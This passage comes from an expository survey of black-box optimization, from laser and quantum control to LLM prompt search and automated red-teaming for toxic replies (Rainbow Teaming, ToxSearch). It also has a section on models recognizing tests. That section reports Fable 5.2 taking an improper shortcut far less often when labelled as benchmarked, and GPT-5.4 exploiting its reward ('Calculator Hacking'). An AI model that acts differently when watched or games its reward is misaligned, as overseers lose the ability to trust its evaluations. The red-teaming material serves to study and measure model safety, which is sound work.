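*u*ₖ₊₁ = *u*ₖ + λ∇*J*(*u*ₖ),

where λ sets the length of the step. Theorists can calculate the gradient from a model. In a black-box loop the experimenter has to measure it, most simply by raising and lowering each variable in turn by a small amount *h*:

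slope for variable *i* ≈ (score with *uᵢ* + *h* − score with *uᵢ* − *h*) / 2*h*.

This takes 2*p* trials per step. If one measurement has a standard deviation of σ, each estimated slope has a standard error of σ/(√2 *h*). A small *h* therefore magnifies the noise, while a large *h* averages the slope over a range in which the landscape may curve.

Changing all the variables at once by random amounts and fitting a flat surface to the scores uses trials more efficiently than changing one variable at a time, because every trial helps estimate every slope. For the same number of trials and the same typical change in each variable, the error in each slope is smaller by a factor of about the square root of the number of variables, or about six for 40 variables. However, the test candidates lie further from the current one, where a flat surface may fit badly.

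In 2009 Roslund and Rabitz used a statistical estimate of the gradient to guide laboratory experiments. They tested the method on three problems, two involving frequency-doubled light and one the excitation of rubidium atoms, and needed as few as about a third of the experiments that a standard genetic algorithm required. These systems are simple by the field's standards, so the saving may not carry over to a large molecule.

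*Assessing three closed-loop learning algorithms by searching for high-quality quantum control* (Yang, Arenz and colleagues, 2020) compared a gradient method with two others on the task of using radio pulses to bring two atomic nuclei in chloroform into a Bell state. In this state, measurements on the two nuclei are as strongly linked as quantum mechanics allows. The pulses had 40 adjustable values. The score was the *fidelity*, which is 1 when the state matches the target exactly, and each estimate of it took three measurements.

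The gradient method measured each slope by adding a quarter-turn of one nucleus at the relevant moment, first in one direction and then in the other. Each step required 80 such tests and one test of the current pulse, for a total of 81 × 3 = 243 measurements. The method isn't purely black-box because it depends on knowing how the nuclei respond to radio pulses.

The second algorithm was an improved version of the Nelder–Mead method. It kept 41 candidates, one more than the number of variables, and repeatedly replaced the worst by moving it through or towards the others. The third, *differential evolution*, is related to the genetic algorithm and makes new candidates by adding the differences between existing ones. It had a population of 10 and ran for up to 75 generations.

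All three algorithms passed a fidelity of 0.99, and Nelder–Mead was the fastest, by a factor of up to six. But measurement errors in this apparatus were only about 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Yang and colleagues simulated larger uncertainties, differential evolution performed best. The choice of algorithm might therefore reasonably depend on how noisy the instrument is and how expensive or plentiful the sample is.

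### Four ways to rewrite a prompt

Crossover on raw text would mostly produce nonsense, because the start of one sentence, cut at a random point, rarely fits the end of another. EvoPrompt, a method from 2023, keeps the genetic algorithm's cycle but uses a language model for crossover and mutation. It starts with a population of prompts and scores each on a set of examples. It then draws two parents, favouring high scorers, and has the model combine them and alter the result, without showing it the parents' mistakes. The model might combine "Decide whether this review is positive or negative" and "Read the text carefully and answer in one word" into "Read the review carefully and answer positive or negative". EvoPrompt scores the child, keeps the best of the old and new prompts, and repeats.

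OPRO, also from 2023, replaces parents with a list of earlier prompts and their scores. It shows the model this list and asks for a new prompt (Dumitrescu, Rusu et al., *Simplicity is Enough*, 2026). It then scores the new prompt, adds it to the list and asks again. The model can detect, say, that the three best prompts all ask for intermediate steps, but the list contains little beyond wording and numbers, so it gives the model little evidence of why those prompts did well.

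A third family uses the written criticism of failures described earlier. In a 2023 method called both APO and ProTeGi, one request to a model produces the criticism and another uses it to edit the prompt. The search keeps the best few prompts after each round and works on all of them, which is called *beam search*. TextGrad, from 2024, extends the idea to systems with several stages. It passes criticism back from the final answer through each earlier stage, with a model call at each, so that criticism of a late failure can guide edits to an early prompt.

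Researchers call such criticism a "textual gradient", but it only loosely resembles a measured slope. The criticism suggests a direction for the edit but not its size, and two criticisms of the same failure may point in opposite directions.

GEPA, the fourth procedure, also edits prompts after reading failures. What sets it apart is how it picks the next prompt to edit. Agrawal and colleagues record every full candidate's score on each question of a validation set, the examples reserved for comparing prompts. Suppose there are four questions and three prompts:

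| Prompt | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question. A leads on three questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. GEPA keeps B, even though it has the worst average, because it contains something that solves question 4.

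GEPA then revises and tests the chosen prompt in the cycle described earlier, with three training questions as the small batch and the validation set as the larger set. In a system with several prompts, GEPA revises them in turn. An optional step called Merge takes two candidates with improvements to different prompts and combines the improved prompts, much like crossover between whole genes.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule by changing only how GEPA picks prompts. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the starting prompts averaged 48.8%. Always editing the current best prompt raised the average to 54.9%, beam search to 54.0% and the Pareto rule to 61.3%. In one run that always edited the current best, the search found a better prompt on its first attempt and spent the rest of its budget trying to improve that prompt.

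### What a thousand model calls buy

Papers count budgets in different units. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, studied a very plain procedure: show a language model a few random examples of the task, ask it for a prompt, score that prompt on a fixed set of questions, and keep the best. Nothing from one round influences the next. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document, Chen tried 20 prompts on 50 questions each. With one request to write each prompt, this makes

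20 × (50 + 1) = 1,020

One rollout of this question-answering system involves four language-model calls: two to summarize documents, one to write a search query and one to answer. The total is therefore 20 × 50 × 4 + 20 = 4,020 calls.

Suppose a simpler system answers each question in one call, with a budget of 1,000 calls and a validation set of 50 questions. The plain procedure uses 51 calls per prompt, so it can try 19 prompts. An evolutionary search in the style of EvoPrompt that starts from ten handwritten prompts uses 500 calls before it generates any new ones. The remaining 500 calls are enough for nine new prompts, which is less than one full generation.

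GEPA uses 50 calls on the starting prompt. Each revision takes seven more: three questions before the change, one rewrite request and three questions after. If one revision in three passes this check, each accepted prompt takes 3 × 7 + 50 = 71 calls, and the budget allows 13 such prompts.

| Procedure | Prompts tried | Scored on all 50 questions | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain proposals | 19 | 19 | 969 |
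| Evolutionary, 10 starting prompts | 19 | 19 | 959 |
| GEPA | 40 | 14 | 973 |

GEPA tries twice as many prompts because it rejects most of them after a check on only three questions. This check is a weak filter. Suppose the current prompt answers 70% of questions correctly and chance decides each answer independently. A revision that is no better would still outscore it on a three-question check 33% of the time, while a revision that raises accuracy to 80% would do so only 42% of the time. Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes a false pass less likely, but GEPA still needs the full validation set to separate better prompts from the rest in most cases. Agrawal and colleagues found that validation took the majority of GEPA's rollouts, and that it had used only 79 to 737 rollouts for learning by the time it reached its best result.

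A small budget allows few revisions. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes a GEPA run capped at 500 calls, with 100 validation questions. If every evaluation counts towards the cap and the check uses three questions, the starting prompt takes 100 calls and each accepted revision takes at least 106, so the run could accept at most three. Davari and colleagues measured between 2,664 and 11,264 calls per run for PromptAgent, an older method that searches a tree of edits guided by criticism.

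### Where the comparisons stand in 2026

GEPA, released in 2025, became the method that later ones tried to outperform. Agrawal and colleagues reported that, with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, GEPA raised the average score over six tasks from 53.0% with the starting prompts to 65.2%. TextGrad reached 59.1%, and MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples, reached 58.7%. Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. On Qwen3 8B, GRPO averaged 48.9% after 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA averaged 54.9% after about 3,900.

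Two studies from November 2026 suggest that much of this gain doesn't depend on GEPA's machinery. Chen ran the plain procedure on the same six tasks. With GPT-4.1 mini the two methods tied on average:

| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | Plain proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across documents) | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| HoVer (checking claims across documents) | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
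| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| PUPA (removing private details from requests) | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

The plain procedure used 55% fewer rollouts and cost 32% less. Its advantage on HoVer, however, came only after Chen gave it 7,068 rollouts, slightly more than GEPA had. With 620, it scored 45.7%. The scores also come from single runs, and a six-point gap on HotpotQA's 300 test questions is only about one and a half standard errors if the two results are independent. The plain procedure narrowed that gap when given 6,120 rollouts, reaching 63.7%.

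Dumitrescu and colleagues at the software company UiPath gave the whole job to a single agent, a language model that can call tools. The agent runs the system, inspects up to 15 of the worst results, edits the prompts and normally undoes the edits if the score falls. It uses no pool of candidates and no Pareto rule. It matched or beat GEPA on most of the same six tasks, with between a seventh and a half as many evaluation rollouts. When GPT-5 wrote the revisions for GPT-4.1 mini, the agent's prompt averaged 54.0% on AIME-2025 over five runs, and GEPA's averaged 44.7%. The exam has only 30 questions, and repeating it reduces the randomness in the answers but not the luck of which questions were set.

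Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable. On AIME-2025 with GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues reported 49.3% before optimization, which is higher than the score Chen measured after optimizing with GEPA. A fair comparison requires running both methods in the same setup, preferably with several complete searches for each.

Weight training sometimes does better than prompt search. Even in GEPA's original tests, GRPO scored 38% on AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B and GEPA scored 32%, a difference of about two questions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites *Naive Prompt Optimization*, in which a simple prompt search was competitive and GRPO was better on some tasks. Wahi warns against reading such results as a ranking of prompts against weights. A prompt method may need few rollouts because its feedback is richer, and weight training may score higher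 because it reaches behaviour that the prompt search never found.

Some methods also train the model that writes the prompts. Chen compared StablePrompt, which updates that model's weights by reinforcement learning, with a version that leaves them fixed. On text classification, the two scored within half a point of each other, and the fixed version cost about a third as much. Training raised scores by 1.8 points on a broad set of exam questions and by 2.3 points on open-ended generation. The trained version led by 4.4 points on a set of tasks where the model had to work out an instruction from examples, but the fixed version caught up after about three times as many passes through the data.

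GEPA can still be useful. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) found that it raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, while a prompt improved by hand gained two points, which could have been chance. Part of GEPA's gain came from rules about format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. Present evidence favors trying plain proposals first and moving to a more complex method if they fall short, which seems most likely to happen on tasks with several steps of searching or reasoning. This evidence comes mostly from small models released in 2025, and it is not yet known whether stronger models narrow or widen the gap between the two approaches.

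### When the proposer can read

Plain proposals work as well as they do because a language model has already learned a lot about tasks and prompts in training. A model asked for a prompt about privacy will probably suggest removing names and addresses before it receives any scores, whereas a random change to a pulse uses no knowledge of chemistry.

Dumitrescu and colleagues found evidence of this prior knowledge when they removed the tools that let their agent examine failures, which left GPT-5 with much less information for its revisions. The reduced agent remained competitive on the public tasks but fell well behind the full version on specialized company workflows, which are unlikely to appear in training data. They infer that GPT-5 had already learned the patterns of the public benchmarks. If so, results on those benchmarks overstate how much any optimizer learns from its trials, and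 a company with an unusual task will probably need the failure reports more.

Those reports can also provide more information per trial than a score does. A score on 50 right-or-wrong questions carries less than six bits of information, while a transcript may show that the system searched for the wrong town. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback even uses an answer key to list the relevant documents that the system has yet to find. In the privacy task, the starting prompt, little more than a request to protect the user's private information, scored 82.3% on validation. An early revision with instructions to replace names, dates, places and links with general terms scored 91.0%. A search given only the first score could have found those rules only by guessing.

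Chen cautions that comparing GEPA with plain proposals doesn't isolate the value of reading transcripts, because GEPA also selects and revises prompts differently. Agrawal and colleagues' test of selection rules supports this caution, since all three versions used the same kind of feedback but their averages differed by up to seven points.

The drawback of this prior knowledge is that the search reaches only what a model is likely to write. A model asked for twenty prompts may return twenty versions of the same polite instruction, though there is little direct evidence on how strongly proposals cluster. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), researchers had a model search for prompts that would change how far an image-reading system relies on shape. They asked it to keep its prompts "simple and creative" to encourage larger changes over minor tweaks. Unlike a genetic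 algorithm, the model sometimes abandoned the search, or maximized the reliance on shape when told to minimize it.

One way to make successive candidates differ in more than wording is to specify the kind of change. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) describes a search whose moves include shortening a prompt, adding examples and reordering its contents. Other methods keep an archive of deliberately different candidates. A language model that revises a prompt after reading its failures also tends to add a rule for each one. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195, with lessons tied to individual tasks.

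## Searching for failures with automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming uses the same loop as prompt optimization to find a model's faults, scoring each prompt by how harmful the model's reply is. Unlike a prompt optimizer, it has to return more than the single best prompt. Any harmful reply is a finding, even if the other 999 trials turn up nothing. But a thousand rewordings of the same prompt count as only one finding, since one repair would probably fix them all.

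A single result also counts for more in red-teaming than in prompt optimization, where a prompt picked because of one lucky batch gives no real gain. If a model gives one dangerous answer in fifty tries, it has failed, as long as the classifier that flagged the answer was right. Further trials are still useful because they show how often the fault occurs, and so how urgent the repair is.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a fault that was found in testing and then repaired. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access to OpenAI's model three weeks before its release. In one early version, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that screen biological requests, and the model on its own rarely refused one set of risky requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. Versions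 with the full safeguards had refused them throughout. The retest did not show how the updated version would respond to requests outside the set.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. It may have stopped too early or covered the wrong inputs, or the classifier may have missed the fault. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks. The revised card states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

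### One good candidate per category

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test cases for another, so people didn't have to write each one by hand. Later methods closed the loop by using the results to choose the next test. In *How Toxic Can You Get?*, Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) had a model repeatedly reword a starting question to make the replies more toxic. Selecting prompts by score alone concentrates the search on whatever works first. For example, once one kind of prompt scores 0.8, rewordings of it will beat an early attempt at a different fault that scores 0.3, and the search may drop that attempt before improving it.

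Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this with *quality-diversity search*, which keeps the best candidates in each of many categories. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites. The developer first divides all possible prompts into a grid of cells, for instance by topic and length. In each turn, the algorithm picks a prompt from the grid, alters it, runs the new prompt and works out which cell it belongs in. The new prompt is added to that cell if the cell is empty, or replaces the prompt already there if it scores higher.

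Each new prompt is compared only with the prompt already in its cell. A short question about fraud that scores 0.3 can replace one that scores 0.2, even if a long question about harassment has already reached 0.9. The finished grid shows the worst reply found in each cell, which helps developers decide what to fix first.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used a grid of 216 cells, formed from six kinds of approach, six ways of writing the text and six ranges of length. The search filled 36 of them, or 17%. Any prompt can enter an empty cell whatever its score, so the other 180 are empty because the search never produced a prompt that fit them, which isn't evidence that the models withstood such prompts. Some of these combinations may be impossible, since the approach and the way of writing partly determine the length.

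On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the four models, no cell scored above 0.4, the value for an ambiguous reply. No cell was meaningfully better than another, so the algorithm had no basis for selection, and Mitra doesn't claim that a longer search would also have failed. A program scored the replies by looking for refusal phrases. Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and found that the program had misjudged about 12% of them, though with so small a sample the true error rate could plausibly be between 6% and 24%. Every prompt also contained the same vague placeholder request. The study is therefore better evidence of how such a search behaves than of how safe the four models were.

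### Categories that form during the search

A fixed grid has cells only for the kinds of fault its designers thought of. *Speciation*, a technique from evolutionary computing, instead forms categories during the search by grouping similar candidates into species. Onkar Shelar and Travis Desell, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, tested speciation in a genetic algorithm that searches for prompts that elicit toxic replies.

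*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) initially evolved prompts without dividing them into species. One language model rewrites and combines prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answers them. Google's Perspective API, an automatic moderation service, rates each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1, and that rating is the prompt's score. Each prompt is tried once. An early version with a fixed population size quickly converged on a single topic and found no toxic replies, so Shelar and Desell let the population grow. They also ran the best prompts on other models, where toxicity fell by roughly half in most cases, which suggests that faults found in one model only partly predict those in another.

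Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, added species. The algorithm measures how far apart two prompts *u* and *v* are by

*d*(*u*, *v*) = 0.7 × text distance + 0.3 × reply distance.

The text distance compares numerical representations of the prompts' meaning. The reply distance compares the two replies' ratings on eight moderation categories, such as insult and threat. Both run from 0 to 1.

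The highest-scoring member of each species is its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25, and otherwise goes to a reserve. Five or more similar prompts in the reserve can form a new species. For example, a text distance of 0.20 and a reply distance of 0.10 give a total of 0.17, so the prompt joins. With a text distance of 0.40 and the same reply distance, the total is 0.31 and the prompt goes to the reserve. Each species keeps only its 25 best members. A species that supplies parents for seven generations without improving stops supplying them, which leaves more of the budget for the others.

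Refusals need separate treatment because they are usually what the developer wants. If a reply matches a phrase on a list of common refusals, the algorithm multiplies its score by 0.85. This discourages prompts that elicit refusals without removing them from the population. The penalty is mild enough that a refusal Perspective rates at 0.40 keeps a score of 0.34 and still outranks a compliant reply rated at 0.30.

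### What species and extra workers changed

In Shelar and Desell's early results, from January 2026, the top scores were higher with species than without. Over five runs of 50 generations each, the highest score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the median of the ten best prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The 95th percentile was almost the same, at 0.30 and 0.31, so the gain was confined to a few of the highest-scoring prompts.

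The advantage of the version with species didn't hold up under a stricter comparison. In *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) ran each method seven times, with about 1,000 trials per run. The version with species had the lowest median peak, followed by the original ToxSearch, and RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming with a fixed grid, had the highest. With only seven runs each, chance could explain these differences. The January comparison had matched the number of generations, so its two versions may not have used equal numbers of trials.

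The effect on coverage depends on how it is measured. Shelar and Desell took the 50 most toxic prompts from each run and calculated their spread, the average distance between two prompts. Every RainbowPlus run had a larger spread than every run of the other two methods. Shelar and Desell also counted clusters of closely related prompts, and by that measure the version with species did better than RainbowPlus. A cluster must contain at least three prompts close together, so fifty unrelated prompts would have a large spread but no clusters, while sixteen sets of three close rewordings would count as sixteen clusters. The cluster count therefore partly rewards near-copies, which is a drawback for a developer who wants to find distinct faults.

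Shelar and Desell also divided the work among several worker processes, with one central program keeping track of the species. Two workers cut the median time for 1,000 trials from 12.8 hours to 7.0, and four cut it to 4.0. The peak score didn't reliably change, but the median number of species was 19 with the ordinary version, 14 with two workers and 40 with four. Shelar and Desell attribute the increase with four workers to the way the central program merges prompts that the workers produce independently.

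The number of species also depends on the distance formula, so it can't be used as a count of faults. On the same 100 starting prompts, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gave seven species, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gave ten, and text distance alone gave none.

A November experiment in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) tested this more directly, with five versions each run ten times for 2,000 trials. The score was the rating for illicit content from OpenAI's moderation tool, so it isn't comparable with the earlier toxicity scores. Two versions compared prompts by text distance, as before, and two by entailment, a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. For each measure, one version grouped prompts around leaders and the other by chains of close neighbours. In a chain, prompts A and C can end up in the same species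 because both are close to B, even if A and C are unrelated.

| Distance | Grouping | Median number of species | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Leaders | 89 | 0.69 |
| Text | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment | Leaders | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Entailment | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | – | 0.60 |

The advantage of chains over leaders may be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.22 with text distance, and from just below zero to 0.32 with entailment. The best prompts also became more alike in every version as the search went on, so neither kind of grouping reliably kept them varied.

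The two versions that reached 0.80 found very different things. Among results scoring above 0.9, the version with text distance had 21 species on 20 topics. The version with entailment had 70 ungrouped prompts on only seven topics, and 34 of them traced back to a single starting question. Shelar and Desell looked through one run and found rewordings of a few starting questions. They recommend reporting scores, species, diversity and topics together, which seems right. However, the topic labels come from the 50 starting prompts, so a fault on a topic that none of those prompts raises could go uncounted.

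### How a success rate depends on the number of tries

Suppose a fault appears with probability *q* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it stays hidden in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A fault that occurs once in a thousand trials on average has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100 trials, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. If the fault rate *q* is 3/*n*, the same formula gives about a 5% chance that all *n* trials come out clean. A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a fault rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

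This limit applies only to conversations sampled at random from the kind of use that matters. In a search, earlier results determine later prompts, and the probability changes from trial to trial:

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ).

A successful search raises *q* over successive trials and can find faults that random sampling would almost never reveal. Another thousand trials add little information if the search is stuck on rewordings of a harmless prompt. Neither a high success rate nor a run that finds no faults estimates how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

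Developers often report the share of test requests that produce a harmful reply within a set number of tries. The number of tries can change how two models rank. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each try, whatever the request, while model B always fails on 1% of requests and never on the rest. With one try per request, the attack success rate is 1% for both. With a hundred tries, it is 63% for A and still 1% for B. A comparison between models or methods therefore means little unless both had the same number of tries.

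The success rate also depends on what counts as a separate case. If a test set contains 50 rewordings of one prompt, all successful, and 50 unrelated prompts that fail, the rate is 50%. Counting the rewordings as one case lowers it to 1 in 51, or about 2%.

The classifier that scores the replies adds its own errors. If it flags a fraction *h* of harmful replies and a fraction *f* of harmless ones, the measured rate is

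*hq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.1%, *h* = 90% and *f* = 1%, the measured rate is 1.1%, about eleven times the true one, and only one flagged reply in twelve is harmful. People therefore have to read the flagged replies, especially after a search, because it also favours prompts that exploit the classifier's errors. Corbo and colleagues had experts compare the replies from their search with those to the starting questions, and the experts judged the search's replies significantly more toxic. This check is better at finding false alarms than harmful replies the classifier missed. In Perspective, for example, toxicity means the kind of rudeness that makes people leave a discussion, so a polite reply with dangerous instructions might score very low.

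### Models that recognize a test

Even an accurate measurement may not predict how a model behaves in real use if the model behaves differently when tested. A model can sometimes infer from the wording or setting that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They usually detect it by looking for signs in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI researchers caution that reasoning about oversight may not stay visible in that text, so this method can miss cases.

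OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, or recognizing that it is being tested, than GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed similarly on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers these results a step backwards, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. His worry is reasonable, but more awareness doesn't prove that a model behaves better when tested. Showing that takes an experiment that changes only what the model knows about its situation.

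In a small experiment of this kind, described the same month in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the unlabelled prompt resembles real use, a labelled test would understate the problem about fivefold. Fable 5.2 may also have treated the unlabelled task as a test, in which case the rate in real use could be higher still.

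If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, a search that starts from recognizable prompts may miss failures. Shelar and Desell took their starting prompts from public collections of harmful questions, which a model could learn to recognize as test material. But such a model's harmful replies would come mostly from prompts that don't look like tests, and a search that maximizes harm would tend to select those prompts. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, and experiments on a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B may not settle the question for stronger models.

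Another approach is to make the tests resemble real use, and Digital Today reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had built a simulation to do this. GPT-5.2 had recognized that it was being tested 99.72% of the time in OpenAI's conventional tests, and the simulation sharply reduced that rate. The simulation also predicted how often most kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. Its estimate was off by a factor of ten or more only for "Calculator Hacking", OpenAI's name for a fault in which GPT-5.4 exploited the way its work earned reward.

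## When the search converges and what a plateau shows

Most searches end in a plateau, where further trials don't improve the score. The score curve looks the same whether the search has found the best input, is trapped at a local optimum, or has run out of new candidates. A short proof rules out such traps in one kind of optical experiment. Physicists have argued since 2004 about whether they can be ruled out in laser control of atoms and molecules, and there is no such proof for prompts.

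### A search that provably reaches the top

A laser beam that passes through a layer of white paint comes out as a random pattern of bright and dark specks. Vellekoop (2008), in *Controlling the Propagation of Light in Disordered Scattering Media*, used a liquid-crystal display to divide a beam into segments and delay each one separately before it reached a layer of white pigment 10 micrometres thick. The score was the light intensity at a target behind the layer.

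Each segment contributes a small wave at the target, which one can picture as an arrow. The layer fixes the arrow's length, and changing the segment's phase φ turns it. The total field is the sum of the arrows, and the intensity is the square of that sum's length. If one segment's arrow has length *a* and the others add up to length *b*, turning the segment's phase gives

*I*(φ) = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab* cos(φ − φ\*).

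This has one peak per cycle, at the phase φ\* that aligns the arrow with the others. Vellekoop located each peak from ten measurements.

The formula rules out local maxima that could trap the search. If no change to any single segment raises the intensity, each arrow points the same way as the sum of the others, so all the arrows are aligned. Arrows of fixed length have their largest possible sum when aligned. According to Vellekoop, setting the segments in turn is therefore certain to reach the global maximum if there is no noise or drift.

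Theory also predicts that, with *N* segments, the maximum intensity should average (*N* − 1)π/4 + 1 times the intensity before optimization, or about 41 times for 52 segments. The experiments levelled off below this. Even simulations that included noise and drift ended 20% to 50% higher than the measurements, possibly because the display slightly changed the light's brightness along with its phase. A search can therefore stop below the theoretical maximum without having reached a trap.

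Drift moves the maximum during the search. The layer's scattering stays the same for hours in some solid samples but only for milliseconds in living tissue. Vellekoop's apparatus needed about 1.2 seconds per segment, so a pass over 1,804 segments took 36 minutes, and the earliest settings were already becoming outdated by the end. If the search keeps cycling through the segments, the intensity levels off when the gains from new measurements only offset the losses from drift.

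A flat stretch can also come from the procedure. Vellekoop compared three procedures on 52 segments, and all reached the same final intensity. One measured every segment before changing any, so its curve stayed flat for 52 steps and then jumped.

The guarantee also depends on the score. In a microscope, many fluorescent spots may light up while the detector records only their total signal, and each spot's signal may rise as the square or cube of the intensity. Osnabrugge, Amitonova and Vellekoop proved that a segment-by-segment search still ends at a maximum of this total, but possibly only a local one (*Blind focusing through strongly scattering media using wavefront shaping with nonlinear feedback*, 2019). They ran the search 100 times with two targets. When the signal rose as the cube of the intensity, a target that started with about 65% of the light was almost always the only one to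 get brighter. The result therefore depended on the starting point, although either target would be an equally good result if both could become equally bright.

### Why quantum landscapes might have no traps

The effect of a laser pulse on a molecule isn't the sum of separate contributions from each colour. Even so, Rabitz and colleagues concluded that a large class of quantum systems has no traps. Their argument covers systems that have a finite number of energy levels and are closed, so they don't interact with their surroundings during the pulse.

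It splits the score into two steps. A pulse ε determines the system's evolution *U*, the rule that gives the final state for every starting state. The evolution then determines the score:

*J*(ε) = *F*(*U*(ε)).

Suppose first that an experimenter could choose *U* directly. An atom has three levels, and the score is 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on which level it ends in. It starts in the level that scores 0.5, and the current evolution leaves it there. Rotating the final state by a small angle θ towards the best level gives a score of 0.5 + 0.5 sin²θ, and rotating it towards the worst gives 0.5 − 0.5 sin²θ. The landscape is flat at θ = 0, but this point is a saddle, meaning that some directions from it lead up and others lead down. Brif and colleagues report that when the score is the average of a measured quantity, every flat point of *F* is a saddle, a global maximum or a global minimum.

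The experimenter actually chooses the pulse, though, and the slope with respect to the pulse is

slope of *J* = (slope of *F*) × (response of *U* to the pulse).

*Local surjectivity* means that for any small change in *U*, some small change in the pulse produces it. Where it holds, *J* can be flat only if *F* is flat too. If *F* has a saddle there, some change in the pulse moves *U* in an uphill direction, so the pulse isn't a trap.

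For a closed system and a score that depends only on the final state, the argument needs three assumptions:

- **Controllability:** for every possible evolution, some pulse produces it in the time allowed, apart from an overall phase that has no physical effect.
- **Unrestricted pulses:** the field can have any shape and strength.
- **Regular critical points:** local surjectivity holds wherever the landscape is flat. A pulse at which it fails is *singular*.

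A search can slow down near a saddle even if all three hold. For example, when the goal is a particular evolution of two quantum bits, one common score runs from −1 to 1, and the theory predicts saddles at −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A curve that flattens near 0.5 may therefore start rising again.

### Pulses at which the argument fails

Pechen and Tannor (2011), in *Are there traps in quantum control landscapes?*, showed that the exceptions include an ordinary kind of atom. It has the same three levels as the example above, but no direct transition connects the starting level to the best one. The atom has to go through the worst level. A weak pulse of strength *f* sends an amplitude proportional to *f* into the worst level and one proportional to *f*² into the best. Probabilities are squared amplitudes, so with every constant set to 1, the score near zero field is roughly

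*J* ≈ 0.5 − 0.5*f*² + 0.5*f*⁴.

At *f* = 0.1, the loss is a hundred times the gain. At zero field, the slope is zero and the score doesn't curve upward in any direction, even though the atom is controllable and a strong enough pulse can reach a score of 1. Pechen and Tannor called zero field a second-order trap. They left open whether it was a true local maximum, but argued that it would hinder the usual search methods almost as much as a true maximum would.

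Rabitz, Ho and colleagues objected in *Comment on "Are There Traps in Quantum Control Landscapes?"* (2012) that they had claimed an absence of traps only at regular points. They also considered the examples artificial, because these combined constant fields with specially chosen systems and goals. In several thousand simulations, the atom's second-order trap made no difference unless the search was deliberately started very close to zero field.

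Both sides had a point. Brif and colleagues had earlier written that controllable closed systems have no traps, and only afterwards added that singular points needed more study, a qualification that was easy to miss. But the simulations are good evidence that a search starting from an ordinary pulse would rarely get stuck in this atom.

Volkov, Myachkova and Pechen later proved, in *Phenomenon of a stronger trapping behavior in Λ-type quantum systems with symmetry* (2024), that zero field isn't a true trap if the atom is controllable and the pulse is long enough. Some pulses push the atom into the worst level and back in a way that cancels the *f*² loss and leaves the small gain. If the three levels are evenly spaced, however, the gain first appears at the eighth power of *f*, and searches have more trouble.

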